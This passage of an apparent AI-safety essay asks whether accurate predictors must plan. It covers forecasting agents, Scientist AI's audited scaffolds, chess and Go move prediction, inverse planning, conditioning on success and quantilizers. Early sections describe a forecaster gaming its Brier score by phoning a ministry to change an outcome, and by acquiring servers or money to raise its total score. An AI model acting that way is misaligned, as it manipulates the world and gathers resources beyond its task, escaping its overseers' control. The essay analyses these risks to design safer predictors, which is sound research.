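The forecaster learns something about what was going to happen by reading the release dates, but it changes what happens by making the telephone call. Both improve its Brier score, and the call improves it more. Reinforcement on that score would favour such calls even if nothing in the system represented the ministry's reaction, because good scores would keep following them. A system that did represent the reaction could choose the call deliberately, and would then be planning how to affect the world.

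Training on past questions removes this incentive, as with Byrnes's already written documents, but training on live questions does not.

A forecaster may also improve its score by acquiring resources. Suppose it answers a hundred questions in sequence and its training rewards the total score. It could neglect the first question, losing 0.05, and use the time to obtain a second server that improves each of the remaining 99 by 0.01. The total would rise by 0.94. Money or access to a private database would serve the same purpose, which is how Yudkowsky reasoned from accuracy to control over resources. The gain disappears if the objective ends with each question and the forecaster cannot carry anything over, or if its resource allowance is fixed and it has no means of enlarging it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for forecasting agents, imposes such an allowance, with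 at most 120 rounds of tool use and 400 calls for each forecasting step.

### How the best AI forecasters gather information

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026, and most of the leading ones look up a lot of information. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that they would stay ahead until mid-2027. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its ForecastBench questions. On September 5th an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works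 with the forecasting start-up Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

These systems usually consist of a general language model inside a scaffold, ordinary program code that determines which queries to make and how to use the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of the system built by FutureSearch, the company that came fifth in the September Cup. The question was whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (further copies of a model, each with its own part of the task), read 16 websites and begun investigating whether many homes could adopt an air-cleaning standard. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent, based on the number of cold viruses, how long drug trials take and how few people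 would use a daily nasal spray.

Other start-ups also put much of their effort into finding information. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Mantic, a British company, gives its system paywalled specialist datasets. Telling the Future argues that speed is the main advantage these systems have over people, since a model can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour. Human forecasters often use judgement because they have no time for analysis.

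The start-ups also select a system's research habits by how accurate its predictions turn out to be, using a method people can't apply to themselves. They give the system a snapshot of old data and ask it about an event that has since happened. Then they wipe its memory, change its instructions or sources, and run it again. This trial and error favours whatever research habits score best, but those habits can't work by changing the outcome, because the event has already happened.

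Accurate forecasts can bring in money, which can pay for more data and computing. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its system disagrees with the market price, and its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6 per cent since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane said that customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions, and that the most advanced systems can formulate their own questions about the future. In these companies, people own the accounts and decide how to spend the proceeds, so whether accurate forecasts lead to more resources depends on their decisions and not on the forecasting system's.

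### What the lookups add to accuracy

The clearest way to measure the value of looking things up is to run the same model with and without access to sources. *Hindcast* (2026) does this on replayed prediction markets with nine models, averaging each result over five runs. Access to an archive of earlier material improved (lowered) the Brier score for eight models and worsened it for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The largest relative improvement was in Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 0.234 to 0.179. A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, so without the archive Qwen3-32B was barely better than that. With the archive, the smaller Qwen3-8B went from 55.8 to 64.7 per cent of questions correct.

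More material did not help much beyond a certain point. Qwen3-8B got 61.0 per cent of questions right when it could look back over only a quarter of the available period, compared with 63.4 per cent when it could use the whole period. Its Brier score hardly changed.

Experiments on past questions can exaggerate the value of search, because a page with an early date may contain later edits that reveal the answer. *ForecastGym* (2026) guards against this with a language model that is given the outcome and flags any item containing information from after the forecast date. Its four main models, which forecast with and without search results, all came out before the questions opened, so they could not have learned the answers in training.

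*Hindcast* shows that having the facts matters, but choosing them is a separate ability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives every model the same relevant recent information and uses reinforcement learning to reward forecasts that turn out well. Rewarding the Brier score alone made the model's answers more accurate. Adding a reward for the correct answer improved accuracy further without worsening the Brier score on the validation questions. The paper suggests this is because the Brier score gives little reward for finding the right answer to a hard question if the model is going to express low confidence anyway. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4 per cent of samples and guessed in the rest. So training on outcomes can improve forecasts even when the model chooses none of its own sources.

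A model can also learn to search without any reward for outcomes. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to imitate records of searches and reasoning, which were produced in a program that hid everything published after the question's date. On 246 ForecastBench questions, averaged over four runs, these models consistently had lower Brier scores than versions trained on other records. The original model was not a useful baseline, because it could not manage several rounds of searching and tended to answer 50 per cent to every question. Training by imitation matters for safety because it gives no extra credit to a search that happened to influence the event.

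### Moving the choices into audited code

The designers of Scientist AI, the proposed predictor without goals, reply directly to the argument that prediction requires planning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers the objection that a competitive system would have to run experiments, search and ask questions, and that a system without agency would lose to one that does these things. It answers that the component that acts can be separate from the one that predicts. People, or a scaffold that they can read and audit, can choose the lookups, while the predictor only gives probabilities.

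They do not write out such a scaffold, but a minimal version might look like this:

```
while the budget for this question lasts:
    for each permitted lookup z:
        value(z) = expected improvement in the answer from z
    run the lookup with the highest value and add its result to the query
return the predictor's probability
```

The predictor can help estimate the values because its training data include records of past tool use, from which it can learn what a given lookup is likely to return. The loop has the same structure as the clinic's, with lookups in place of treatments. The system still searches over outcomes, but the search is now set out in a few lines that state the objective, the permitted actions and the budget, instead of being hidden in the network's weights. An auditor could see from those lines that telephoning a ministry is not a permitted action. This is better than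 hoping that training did not produce a similar loop inside a network, although the whole system still has as much agency as the scaffold gives it.

Which calls the scaffold makes then depends on how it measures "improvement". Bengio and colleagues permit a tool call only if it reduces the predictor's approximation error on the current question, which is the gap between its answer and the one that ideal reasoning from the data would give. They also require that the result enter the predictor purely as information and that the calls not train the predictor to steer the world. The error condition suits calculations better than facts. A cloud simulation brings the forecast closer to what the existing data imply, whereas a new satellite picture changes what the data imply. The scaffold needs some other rule for valuing facts. If it picked the lookup that would leave the answer most certain, it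 would pick the telephone call whenever the list allowed one. A safer rule would credit the call for what the press officer says but not for the publication it sets off. Applying that rule requires a causal model of the lookup's effects.

The reply doesn't estimate how much accuracy this arrangement would lose. *Hindcast* shows that giving up lookups altogether would greatly reduce accuracy, but Scientist AI would keep them. It would only give up training the predictor on what follows from its lookups. That loss may be small for short questions, since a limited archive already provides most of the benefit and models can improve with sources they did not choose. It could be larger for long investigations. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. This gap gives a rough idea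 of how much good scaffolding helps, though the specialised systems also have better data.

The harder problem is that someone writing fixed code is unlikely to anticipate that a question about colds should lead to a standard for cleaning air. In FutureSearch's system, the scaffold supplies prompts, tools and advice, but a language model chooses what to investigate next, so an audit of the code would miss the most important choices. Bengio and colleagues allow a learned component to select tool calls, provided its training rewards improvements in the predictor's own training objective and not any downstream effect. Their predictor also has a learned component that proposes which intermediate statements to consider, so trained weights would do some of the planning over computations even without the tool selector. They leave the design of a full tool-using agent to later work, and warn that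 training the predictor itself through live interaction and downstream feedback would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

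## Whether predicting a planner requires planning

People would ask a predictor many questions about planners, such as what a rival company will charge next year or how a mathematician will approach a problem. A predictor with no goals of its own may still have to work out these plans. The strong version of this claim is that predicting what a competent planner will do takes work equivalent to the planner's own. If this is right, an accurate predictor of people would have to plan about as well as the best human planners, however its engineers trained it.

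### Hard problems and their solutions

The argument that predicting a planner requires planning is about computation. Suppose a delivery firm reliably finds the shortest route through forty towns, and a predictor that has seen only the list of towns gives most of its probability to the route the firm will choose. The predictor's most probable route is then the shortest route. The predictor has in effect solved the firm's problem, so it needed at least as much computation as the fastest method for solving such problems.

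Prediction can even be harder than the activity it predicts. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer might pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A predictor that has read only "8,633" has to factor it to know that 89 comes next. If the writer had put the primes first, the predictor would only have had to multiply. Predicting a news report is also harder than writing it, because the reporter saw what happened and the predictor has to forecast it. Similarly, people make slips without trying, but predicting which slip comes next takes a detailed model of the person.

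Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. Some commenters disputed this. One argued that being human also has no upper limit on performance, since people could always do better at what they attempt. The objectors accepted a weaker conclusion, that training on text keeps rewarding better prediction after a network reaches human ability.

A reward for solving hard problems doesn't guarantee that a network will solve them. A predictor that cannot factor 8,633 can spread its probability over the 25 primes below 100, and its average score will barely worsen if such problems are rare. The argument also applies only to planners that succeed, and only to questions about the plan itself. A spectator can be almost certain that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to name any of the winning moves. Much of what people do is habitual, so a predictor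 can usually forecast someone's route to work next Monday from the route they took last Monday.

These shortcuts are less useful the longer the planner has thought about a new problem. To predict what a mathematician will have proved after two weeks, a predictor must break the problem into parts and, like the storm forecaster, decide which parts to spend computing time on. It must be at least as good as the mathematician at choosing productive steps, though it need not take the same ones. Training may produce a method for doing this that the engineers do not understand and cannot easily inspect.

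### Planning in advance

A predictor can also avoid planning when asked a question by using the results of earlier planning. At the clinic, a note that reads "C, then A" gives the best course of treatment without any search. Producing a planner's answers directly from a trained network is called amortised planning. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a network, built by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching during the game. The network learned from values that a chess engine had calculated by search, so search was still necessary but took place before training.

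Such a network can't look up each position, because most games soon reach positions that have never occurred before. It has to generalise from the engine's answers, and one way to do that is to look a few moves ahead internally, as Leela's network does. Storing a planner's answers is therefore not sharply distinct from planning.

Searching for a plan and recalling a stored one differ most when the problem changes. If bacteria at the clinic became resistant to treatment A, a search through the updated table would return a new plan, while the note would still read "C, then A". A predictor with only stored answers should therefore predict planners well when they face familiar problems and badly when they face new ones. This also limits what it could plan by itself in an unfamiliar situation, though its stored plans are as usable as any others. Amortisation does not refute the claim about equivalent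 work, because somebody has already done the work and the predictor uses the results.

### Predicting chess and Go moves

In board games, researchers can directly test how much planning contributes to prediction by running the same predictor with and without search. If strong players calculate more than weak ones, search should improve predictions of strong players' moves more.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started from Maia, a set of networks that imitate players on the chess website Lichess. Each network had learned from roughly 10 million games between players in a narrow band of ratings. These ratings follow the Elo system, in which a 100-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent. Jacob and colleagues added a tree search of 50 playouts per move, each of which follows one line of play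 and estimates how it will turn out. At each position on the way, the playout takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × τ × √N / (n + 1).

Q is the average result of the lines tried so far with that move, and τ is the probability Maia gives to a person choosing it. n is the number of earlier playouts that tried the move, and N is the number that tried any move. The researchers set the constant c. Suppose that after 49 playouts Maia's favourite move (τ = 0.6) has had 39 visits with an average result of 0.50, while a less human-looking move (τ = 0.1) has had 9 visits with an average of 0.58. With c = 5, the next playout goes to the favourite, which scores 1.03 against 0.93. With c = 2, it goes to the other move, which scores 0.72 against 0.71. Lowering c therefore shifts the search from the moves a person would probably play towards those with the best average result.

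Zhang and colleagues used a similar search with Allie, a network that learned from 91 million Lichess games and also predicts how long a person will think about each move. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had the chess engine Stockfish score the 16 most probable moves from a recent Maia network. A small second network then learned to adjust Maia's probabilities using these scores. The table shows how often each system's top guess matched the move played.

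| System | Players predicted | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Maia | Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Maia | Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Allie | Chess, all ratings | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| Matilda | Chess, rated above 3000, blitz | 60.1% | 66.1% |
| Go network of Jacob and colleagues | Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Without any search, the networks predicted more than half the moves at every level, so approximate models capture much of what planners do. Search improved accuracy very little for the weakest players and more for better ones. The figures for Maia and the Go network are the best of five settings of c, which slightly overstates the benefit of search, and the gain of 0.2 points for 1100-rated players is only about twice the standard error. The best setting fell from 5 for the two weaker groups to 2 for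 the 1900-rated players, so search could override Maia's guess more often for them. At c = 0.5, accuracy on 1100-rated players dropped to 47.4 per cent, presumably because the search found good moves that these players miss.

The share of moves a model predicts correctly understates how much planning matters, because a few moves can decide a game. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play people on Lichess as part of a 7,483-game trial. Without search, Allie performed at 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. With a search that ran longer wherever Allie expected a person to think longer, it performed at 2528. Yet search raised the share of correctly predicted moves by only 0.2 percentage points across all ratings, and improved predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher. A predictor can therefore match a strong planner on most decisions and still be a much weaker planner.

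### Where Matilda's gain comes from

Matilda's gain of six points is by far the largest, but the second network had also trained on millions of extra moves by strong players. To separate the effect of the engine's scores from that of the extra data, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on the same data with the same random seed, one with the scores and one without. The difference in their log loss, which penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to the move a person played, measures the contribution of search. The scores improved log loss by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 per cent for those between 2900 and 3000, and 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. The version without scores improved on Maia by only about 0.5 per cent.

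So this design gained little from extra data and a great deal from search. A larger network might still have learned some of what search supplied, since the second network had just 1.7 million parameters and could not change Maia itself. But data would be limited. At least three quarters of the raw data above a 3000 rating came from chess programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. After Carlson removed them, the test for that group covered 105 players.

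Matilda's overall improvement of under 0.6 per cent for players below 2800 does not show that search is useless for predicting them. The engine scores covered only players above 2800, plus the slower "rapid" games of players above 2500. Matilda therefore had no search results for blitz games by players between 2500 and 2800, and its small gains there do not test whether search helps. In rapid games between 2700 and 2800, where it did have scores, log loss improved by 6.8 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent in blitz. Some of that difference is probably because Maia was trained only on blitz games and had more room to improve on rapid ones.

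The steep rise near the top has a similar complication. Maia's training set contained no more data from all players above 2600 combined than from a single 100-point band below that level. Its predictions for a 3000-rated player therefore rest on little evidence, and search may be compensating for the lack of data as well as for the player's deeper calculation.

Carlson also separated the positions by what the player did. When Maia's top move was a clear mistake and the player chose Stockfish's top move, adding the engine scores improved log loss by 41 per cent. When the player chose a move other than Stockfish's top move, the scores made log loss about 4 per cent worse. Any method that shifts probability towards the engine's move will show this pattern. The gains outweigh the losses because players at this level choose the engine's top move about half the time, and Maia without the scores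 underestimates how often they will.

Stockfish solves the grandmaster's problem in its own way, and Matilda's second network has learned how often strong players reach the same answer. Matilda does not reconstruct the grandmaster's thoughts. The claim about equivalent work holds up best if it means that the predictor needed a solution to the player's problem, which a completely different planner could supply. Replacing Stockfish with Lc0, the engine version of Leela, gave almost the same improvement up to 3000 and a smaller improvement, 6.6 per cent, above 3000.

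The predictor can also reduce this work. Carlson fitted a simple statistical model to estimate, before any search, how much each position would benefit from one. Using these estimates to allocate half the usual computation preserved 82 per cent of the improvement, compared with 51 per cent when the same amount was allocated without them.

Go gives a further check, because the imitation network there has proper training data for professionals. Search improved log loss by 1.8 per cent for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2 per cent for those from 2025, but had roughly no effect for strong amateurs. The difference between professionals and amateurs may partly reflect the search method. The professionals' positions received a separate search for every candidate move, while the amateurs' positions received a search that used less computation and scored only about a third of the candidates.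 Both sets of professional games were searched in the same way, and the earlier set came before the program AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. The improvement in both sets therefore suggests that search was not merely helping to predict moves that players had memorised from computers.

### Reading a plan and running the planner

Sometimes a predictor has access to what the planner has already worked out. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared ways of predicting AI agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if it got all five right.

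One of the agents was MuZero, which runs an explicit search through a learned model of the game before each action. A predictor given only the current position and action was right about 40 per cent of the time after training on 50,000 steps of play. When Chung and colleagues also gave it the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most, its accuracy rose to 87 per cent because it no longer had to reproduce the search. The predictor still made errors, partly because MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan.

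Chung and colleagues also ran copies of agents in a learned model of the game and observed what the copies did. For two agents that don't search explicitly, this gave more accurate forecasts than MuZero's plans did. But when the researchers made the model worse, for instance by shrinking it or adding random events it couldn't represent, this method's forecasts of actions generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. A slightly wrong model can put the copy in a situation the real agent never meets, where the copy may behave quite differently. A plan can remain informative even when the model used to make it is poor, because the agent will still try to follow it.

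They did not simulate the agents that plan explicitly. Simulating each action would have required another search from an imagined position, and therefore a model that looked twice as far ahead. Simulating planners like these means repeating their planning. Reading an agent's plan avoids this, but only because the agent has already done the planning, and few human planners leave a record that can be read this way.

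### Inferring the goal

Without access to a plan, a predictor can work backwards from people's actions to their probable goals, and then forwards to what they will do next. Cognitive scientists call the backward step inverse planning and use it to model how people infer one another's intentions. It is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Estimating P(actions | goal), the probability that somebody with a particular goal would act in this way, involves planning because the predictor has to find out which actions serve that goal.

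Suppose the predictor has the clinic's table of recovery probabilities and is observing a doctor. It considers three possible goals. It also assumes that the doctor picks the best treatment for her goal 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. Her first treatment is C. With invented starting probabilities, the calculation goes as follows:

| Possible goal | Probability before | Best first treatment | Probability of choosing C | Probability after seeing C | Best second treatment |
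|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery within two weeks | 0.50 | C | 0.80 | 0.875 | A |
| Recovery this week | 0.49 | A | 0.10 | 0.107 | A |
| Continued illness | 0.01 | C | 0.80 | 0.018 | C |

The doctor's choice of C as the first treatment nearly rules out the possibility that the doctor thinks only one week ahead. It also makes the harmful goal more probable, because C is the best first treatment both for curing the patient within two weeks and for keeping the patient ill. If the patient is still ill, the predictor gives a probability of 79 per cent that the second treatment will be A, 11 per cent that it will be C and 10 per cent that it will be B.

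To get these figures, the predictor searched for the most effective way to keep a patient ill. The result added just over one percentage point to the forecast of C. Most of the rest of the 11 per cent comes from the chance that a well-meaning doctor will make a mistake.

A predictor may plan competently and still infer the wrong goal. Suppose it assumes that the doctor's goal is to close each file within two weeks. As long as files close only when patients recover, pursuing this goal leads to the same treatments as trying to help patients recover, so the forecasts will be good. If the clinic later lets doctors close a file by transferring the patient elsewhere, the predictor might forecast a clever series of transfers that no doctor there would consider. If the clinic used these forecasts as advice, it would get a competent plan for the wrong goal.

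This mistake is most dangerous in a system that plans better than it infers goals. A perfectly accurate predictor would not make it, and a predictor that could hardly plan would not produce anything clever enough to be dangerous. A system between these extremes is plausible, because searching for good plans and learning what people want depend on different evidence. More training data would help only if it included situations in which the competing goals lead to different actions. Until it saw such situations, a well-calibrated predictor would keep some probability on each goal, so the clearest danger comes from a predictor that is too confident about what the planner wants.

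### A search for somebody else's goal

When a predictor forecasts a person's plan by working it out, it runs a real search, but the objective is that person's. Like the chess predictor's comparison of moves, this search is within-universe in Byrnes's terms, because the clinic's predictor uses the plan for continued illness only to calculate a probability. Predicting planners therefore gives no direct reason for the predictor to acquire a goal about the world. It does mean that the system has the ability to plan for many goals, including harmful ones.

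The predictor also covers a range of possible people rather than simulating a single one. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt (2023) points out that a language model's prediction covers a distribution over all the processes that might have produced the text so far. His example is the beginning of a news story in which the politician John McCain was seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The output of the model he tried strongly suggested that the story came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but left open which of its writers had produced it. The clinic's predictor likewise averages over three kinds of doctor, and its forecast matches none of them exactly.

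A forecast of a planner becomes much more like a planner when somebody samples from the forecast and acts on the sample. Choosing the second treatment at random, using the predictor's probabilities of 79, 11 and 10 per cent, produces a policy that behaves roughly like the doctor, including her planning. About one patient in nine would get C after C, a sequence that leaves 90 per cent of the patients who receive it ill.

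A predictor's high accuracy on the records of real planners does little to guarantee that the long plans it writes will resemble theirs. Greenblatt describes an artificial model that reserves 1 per cent of its probability at each step for a special word that never appears in real text. After that word, the model can continue in any way its designer chooses. This raises the model's loss on real text by only about 0.01 per word. But if the model generates 1,000 words, the probability that the special word appears among them is 99.996 per cent.

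## Conditioning a predictor on a desired outcome

Conditioning a predictor on an event means restricting its distribution to the cases in which that event happens. When the event is a success, the actions that tend to cause it become more probable. For example, if a predictor forecasts what a doctor would do, sampling from it gives treatment about as good as the doctor's. A clinic can get better treatment from the same predictor by conditioning on the case ending well.

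Suppose the doctors in the clinic's records wrote down a two-week plan for each patient, picking at random from the nine possible plans. Without any information about the outcome, the predictor gives each plan a probability of 11.1 per cent. If the clinic adds that the patient recovered, Bayes' rule gives

P(plan | recovery) = P(plan) × P(recovery | plan) / P(recovery).

The overall recovery rate is 54.9 per cent and C followed by A cures 76 per cent of patients, so conditioning on recovery raises that plan's probability to 15.4 per cent and makes it the most probable. The clinic could also ask which plan a doctor had used if ten patients in a row recovered on it. C followed by A then has a probability of 60 per cent, and B followed by A has 26 per cent. The objective came from the question, and calculating the answer compared the plans, although nobody had written a loop over treatments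 or given the predictor a preference for recovery.

### Planning as inference

Researchers call this way of planning control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes a general version, which adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to every time step. The variable is "yes" with probability e^r, where r is the reward at that step and is never above zero. Conditioning on "yes" at every step makes the probability of each course of events proportional to

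P(course of events) × e^(total reward).

Suppose a commuter's reward is minus the minutes of delay, and two equally popular roads have delays of one minute and three minutes. Conditioning makes the quicker road e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. Doubling the rewards raises the ratio to about 55. As the rewards grow, the conditional forecast approaches ordinary optimisation, which always picks the quicker road.

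Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a transformer on records of play in which the return, meaning the total reward still to come, appears before each action. To choose actions, they give the network a high target return, carry out the action it predicts, and subtract each reward from the target as it arrives. In their simplest example, they trained the network only on random walks through a graph, yet it produced shortest paths when they asked for the highest possible return.

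Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on simulated walking and running robots, where an expert scores 100. CQL, a leading conventional method, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of the data averaged 46.4. Decision Transformer was also competitive with CQL on three of four Atari games but far behind on the fourth. Chen and colleagues found that imitating only the best episodes often worked about as well as Decision Transformer when data were plentiful. Much of the benefit may therefore come from picking out the good episodes.

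### A limit on harm

Conditioning can also make harmful actions more probable, but only up to a limit. If E is the success and H is some harm, then

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E),

because harm and success cannot occur together more often than harm occurs at all. The amount of selection, in bits, is log₂(1/P(E)), so each extra bit halves the share of cases that remain. The table shows the limit for a harm with a base probability of one in a million.

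| Base probability of the success | Bits of selection | Highest possible probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | No limit |

The probability of harm reaches this limit if every harmful case also counts as a success. For example, if the clinic conditions on the file reading "recovered", tampering with the file always counts as a success. The probability of a harm unrelated to the success stays at one in a million, however rare the success is.

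The limit still holds if somebody carries out the plan on new patients, because conditioning multiplies a plan's probability by P(E | plan)/P(E), which is at most 1/P(E) and often less. Ten recoveries in a row had a base probability of one in 84 (6.4 bits), but conditioning on them made the plan of C followed by A only 5.4 times as probable (2.4 bits), because the rest of the selection was for lucky patients.

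Conditioning again after bad luck can remove the protection, and return-conditioned policies condition again at every step. Suppose a standard treatment cures 90 per cent of patients, and the only cure for the rest is a dangerous procedure that always works but that doctors attempt in one such case in a million. If the clinic conditions once on recovery and follows the complete plan it gets, it will almost never perform the procedure. If it conditions on recovery again whenever the standard treatment fails, it is conditioning on a one-in-a-million event, and the resulting plan is always the procedure, so one patient in ten will undergo it.

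### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same arithmetic in a 2016 workshop paper to design an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. An action drawn from the base distribution has probability q of being in that fraction, so no harm can become more than 1/q times as probable. Expected harm is limited by the same factor, so picking from the top 10 per cent does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as drawing from the base distribution.

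With q at one third, a quantilizer at the clinic would choose among the three best plans and cure 69 per cent of patients. With q at one ninth, it would always choose C followed by A. A quantilizer selects more efficiently than conditioning on ten recoveries, because it ranks plans by expected results and so does not select for luck. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. However, someone has to build the ranking, while conditioning only requires asking the predictor a question.

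*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. The limit on harm is useful only if harm is rare in the base distribution. When that distribution comes from human behaviour, the objective must penalise the harmful things people often do, and the limit can deal with the rare ones. *When to use quantilization* argues that people who specify an objective may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

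A trained predictor may also have the wrong base distribution, because training does little to correct small errors about rare events, such as the special word in Greenblatt's example. Suppose the predictor gives a harmful action a probability of one in ten thousand instead of one in a million. Conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand success can then raise that probability to as much as one in ten, instead of one in a thousand. Conditioning on a very rare success may also lead the predictor to infer a different kind of author, such as another AI.

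According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Repetition is a problem because the increases in probability multiply. If each of two decisions can make an action ten times as probable, a harm that needs a particular pair of actions can become a hundred times as probable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the practical objection that uniformly weaker optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. This is not an objection to the limit itself.

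### Selecting for luck

Conditioning on success also changes the forecast of events that nobody controls. Suppose the commuter can take a bridge, which is equally likely to have no delay or a ten-minute delay, or a tunnel, which always has a two-minute delay. The tunnel's delay is three minutes shorter on average. But under Levine's formula the bridge has a weight of ½ × e^0 + ½ × e^−10, or 0.50, and the tunnel has a weight of e^−2, or 0.14. The conditional forecast gives the commuter a 79 per cent chance of taking the bridge, because conditioning removes nearly all the days when the bridge is slow.

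Levine calls such behaviour optimistic and risk-seeking. His remedy works by making the optimisation explicit. It holds the probabilities of outside events fixed and optimises only the actions. The weights then depend on the average delays, and the tunnel gets 95 per cent.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling game in which more data do not help. The records contain three actions in equal numbers. The first always pays 1, the second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. A model conditioned on a payment of 1 takes the first action two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, for an average of −0.17.

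This is consistent with Russo (2026), whose *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that acting on exact conditioning never makes success less frequent. The chance of receiving exactly 1 rises from 50 to 83 per cent, but that definition of success ignores the size of the losses. Russo warns that replacing a range of returns with a success threshold can improve results on the threshold measure while worsening them on the true objective.

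Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target leaves its predictions of the environment unchanged. Their method, ESPER, groups recorded games so that a game's group gives no information about its luck, and then conditions on the group's average return. On the gambling game, ESPER scored 1.0, the maximum, while Decision Transformer scored −0.02. ESPER also scored higher in Connect Four (0.99 to 0.80) and the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 to 0.57).

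Luck matters less in nearly deterministic tasks. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves an upper bound on lost performance. One term in the bound is ε × H², where ε is the chance of a surprise at each step and H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps with a maximum return of 100, this term allows a loss of 10 if the chance of a surprise is one in a thousand. If the chance is one in a hundred, it allows a loss of 100, which is the entire return, so the bound guarantees nothing. The result also requires data that cover the desired behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these conditions are strictly stronger than those for dynamic programming, a standard planning method.

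A model that conditions on a company's success may describe a reckless plan that happened to work, because carrying out a business plan involves luck. Writing text doesn't involve this kind of luck, because each word the model chooses becomes part of the text.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

A predictor's own actions can also mislead it about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. The records include the expert's choice and the prize, but not what the expert learned beforehand. A predictor trained on these records gives each box a 50 per cent chance of being chosen and correctly expects the expert to find the prize.

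If the predictor chooses a box by sampling from that forecast, it still predicts that the prize is certain, although the real chance is 50 per cent. When the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there is

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1,

because the expert would not have opened box 1 if the prize were in box 2. When the model opens box 1 at random, the calculation should be

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½,

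because the model was equally likely to open box 1 wherever the prize was. This error is an auto-suggestive delusion. To avoid it, the model must treat its own actions as interventions, which have effects but carry no information about hidden causes. That requires knowing which facts influenced the expert's choices, and records of behaviour may not include them.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". That guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing. In human writing, such a statement usually comes from somebody who knew the answer, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

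Hidden information can also undermine the limit on harm. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug only after checking for an allergy, but the predictor's training records leave out the check. Those records contain no allergic reactions to the drug, so the predictor gives such reactions almost no probability, whichever successful outcome the clinic conditions on. If the clinic then prescribes by sampling from the predictor, nobody checks for the allergy and some allergic patients get the drug. The limit applies to real patients only if the base distribution describes what happens when the predictor chooses the treatment.

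### Good first moves that predict failure

Douglas and colleagues call the other failure predictor-policy incoherence. It can occur even when nothing is hidden, if the clinic asks the predictor for one treatment at a time instead of a complete plan. The random doctors cured 57 per cent of patients when they started with A, 56 per cent with B and 52 per cent with C, because only a third of those who started with C had planned to follow it with A. Given recovery, A is therefore the most probable first treatment, at 34 per cent, and C the least probable, at 32 per cent.

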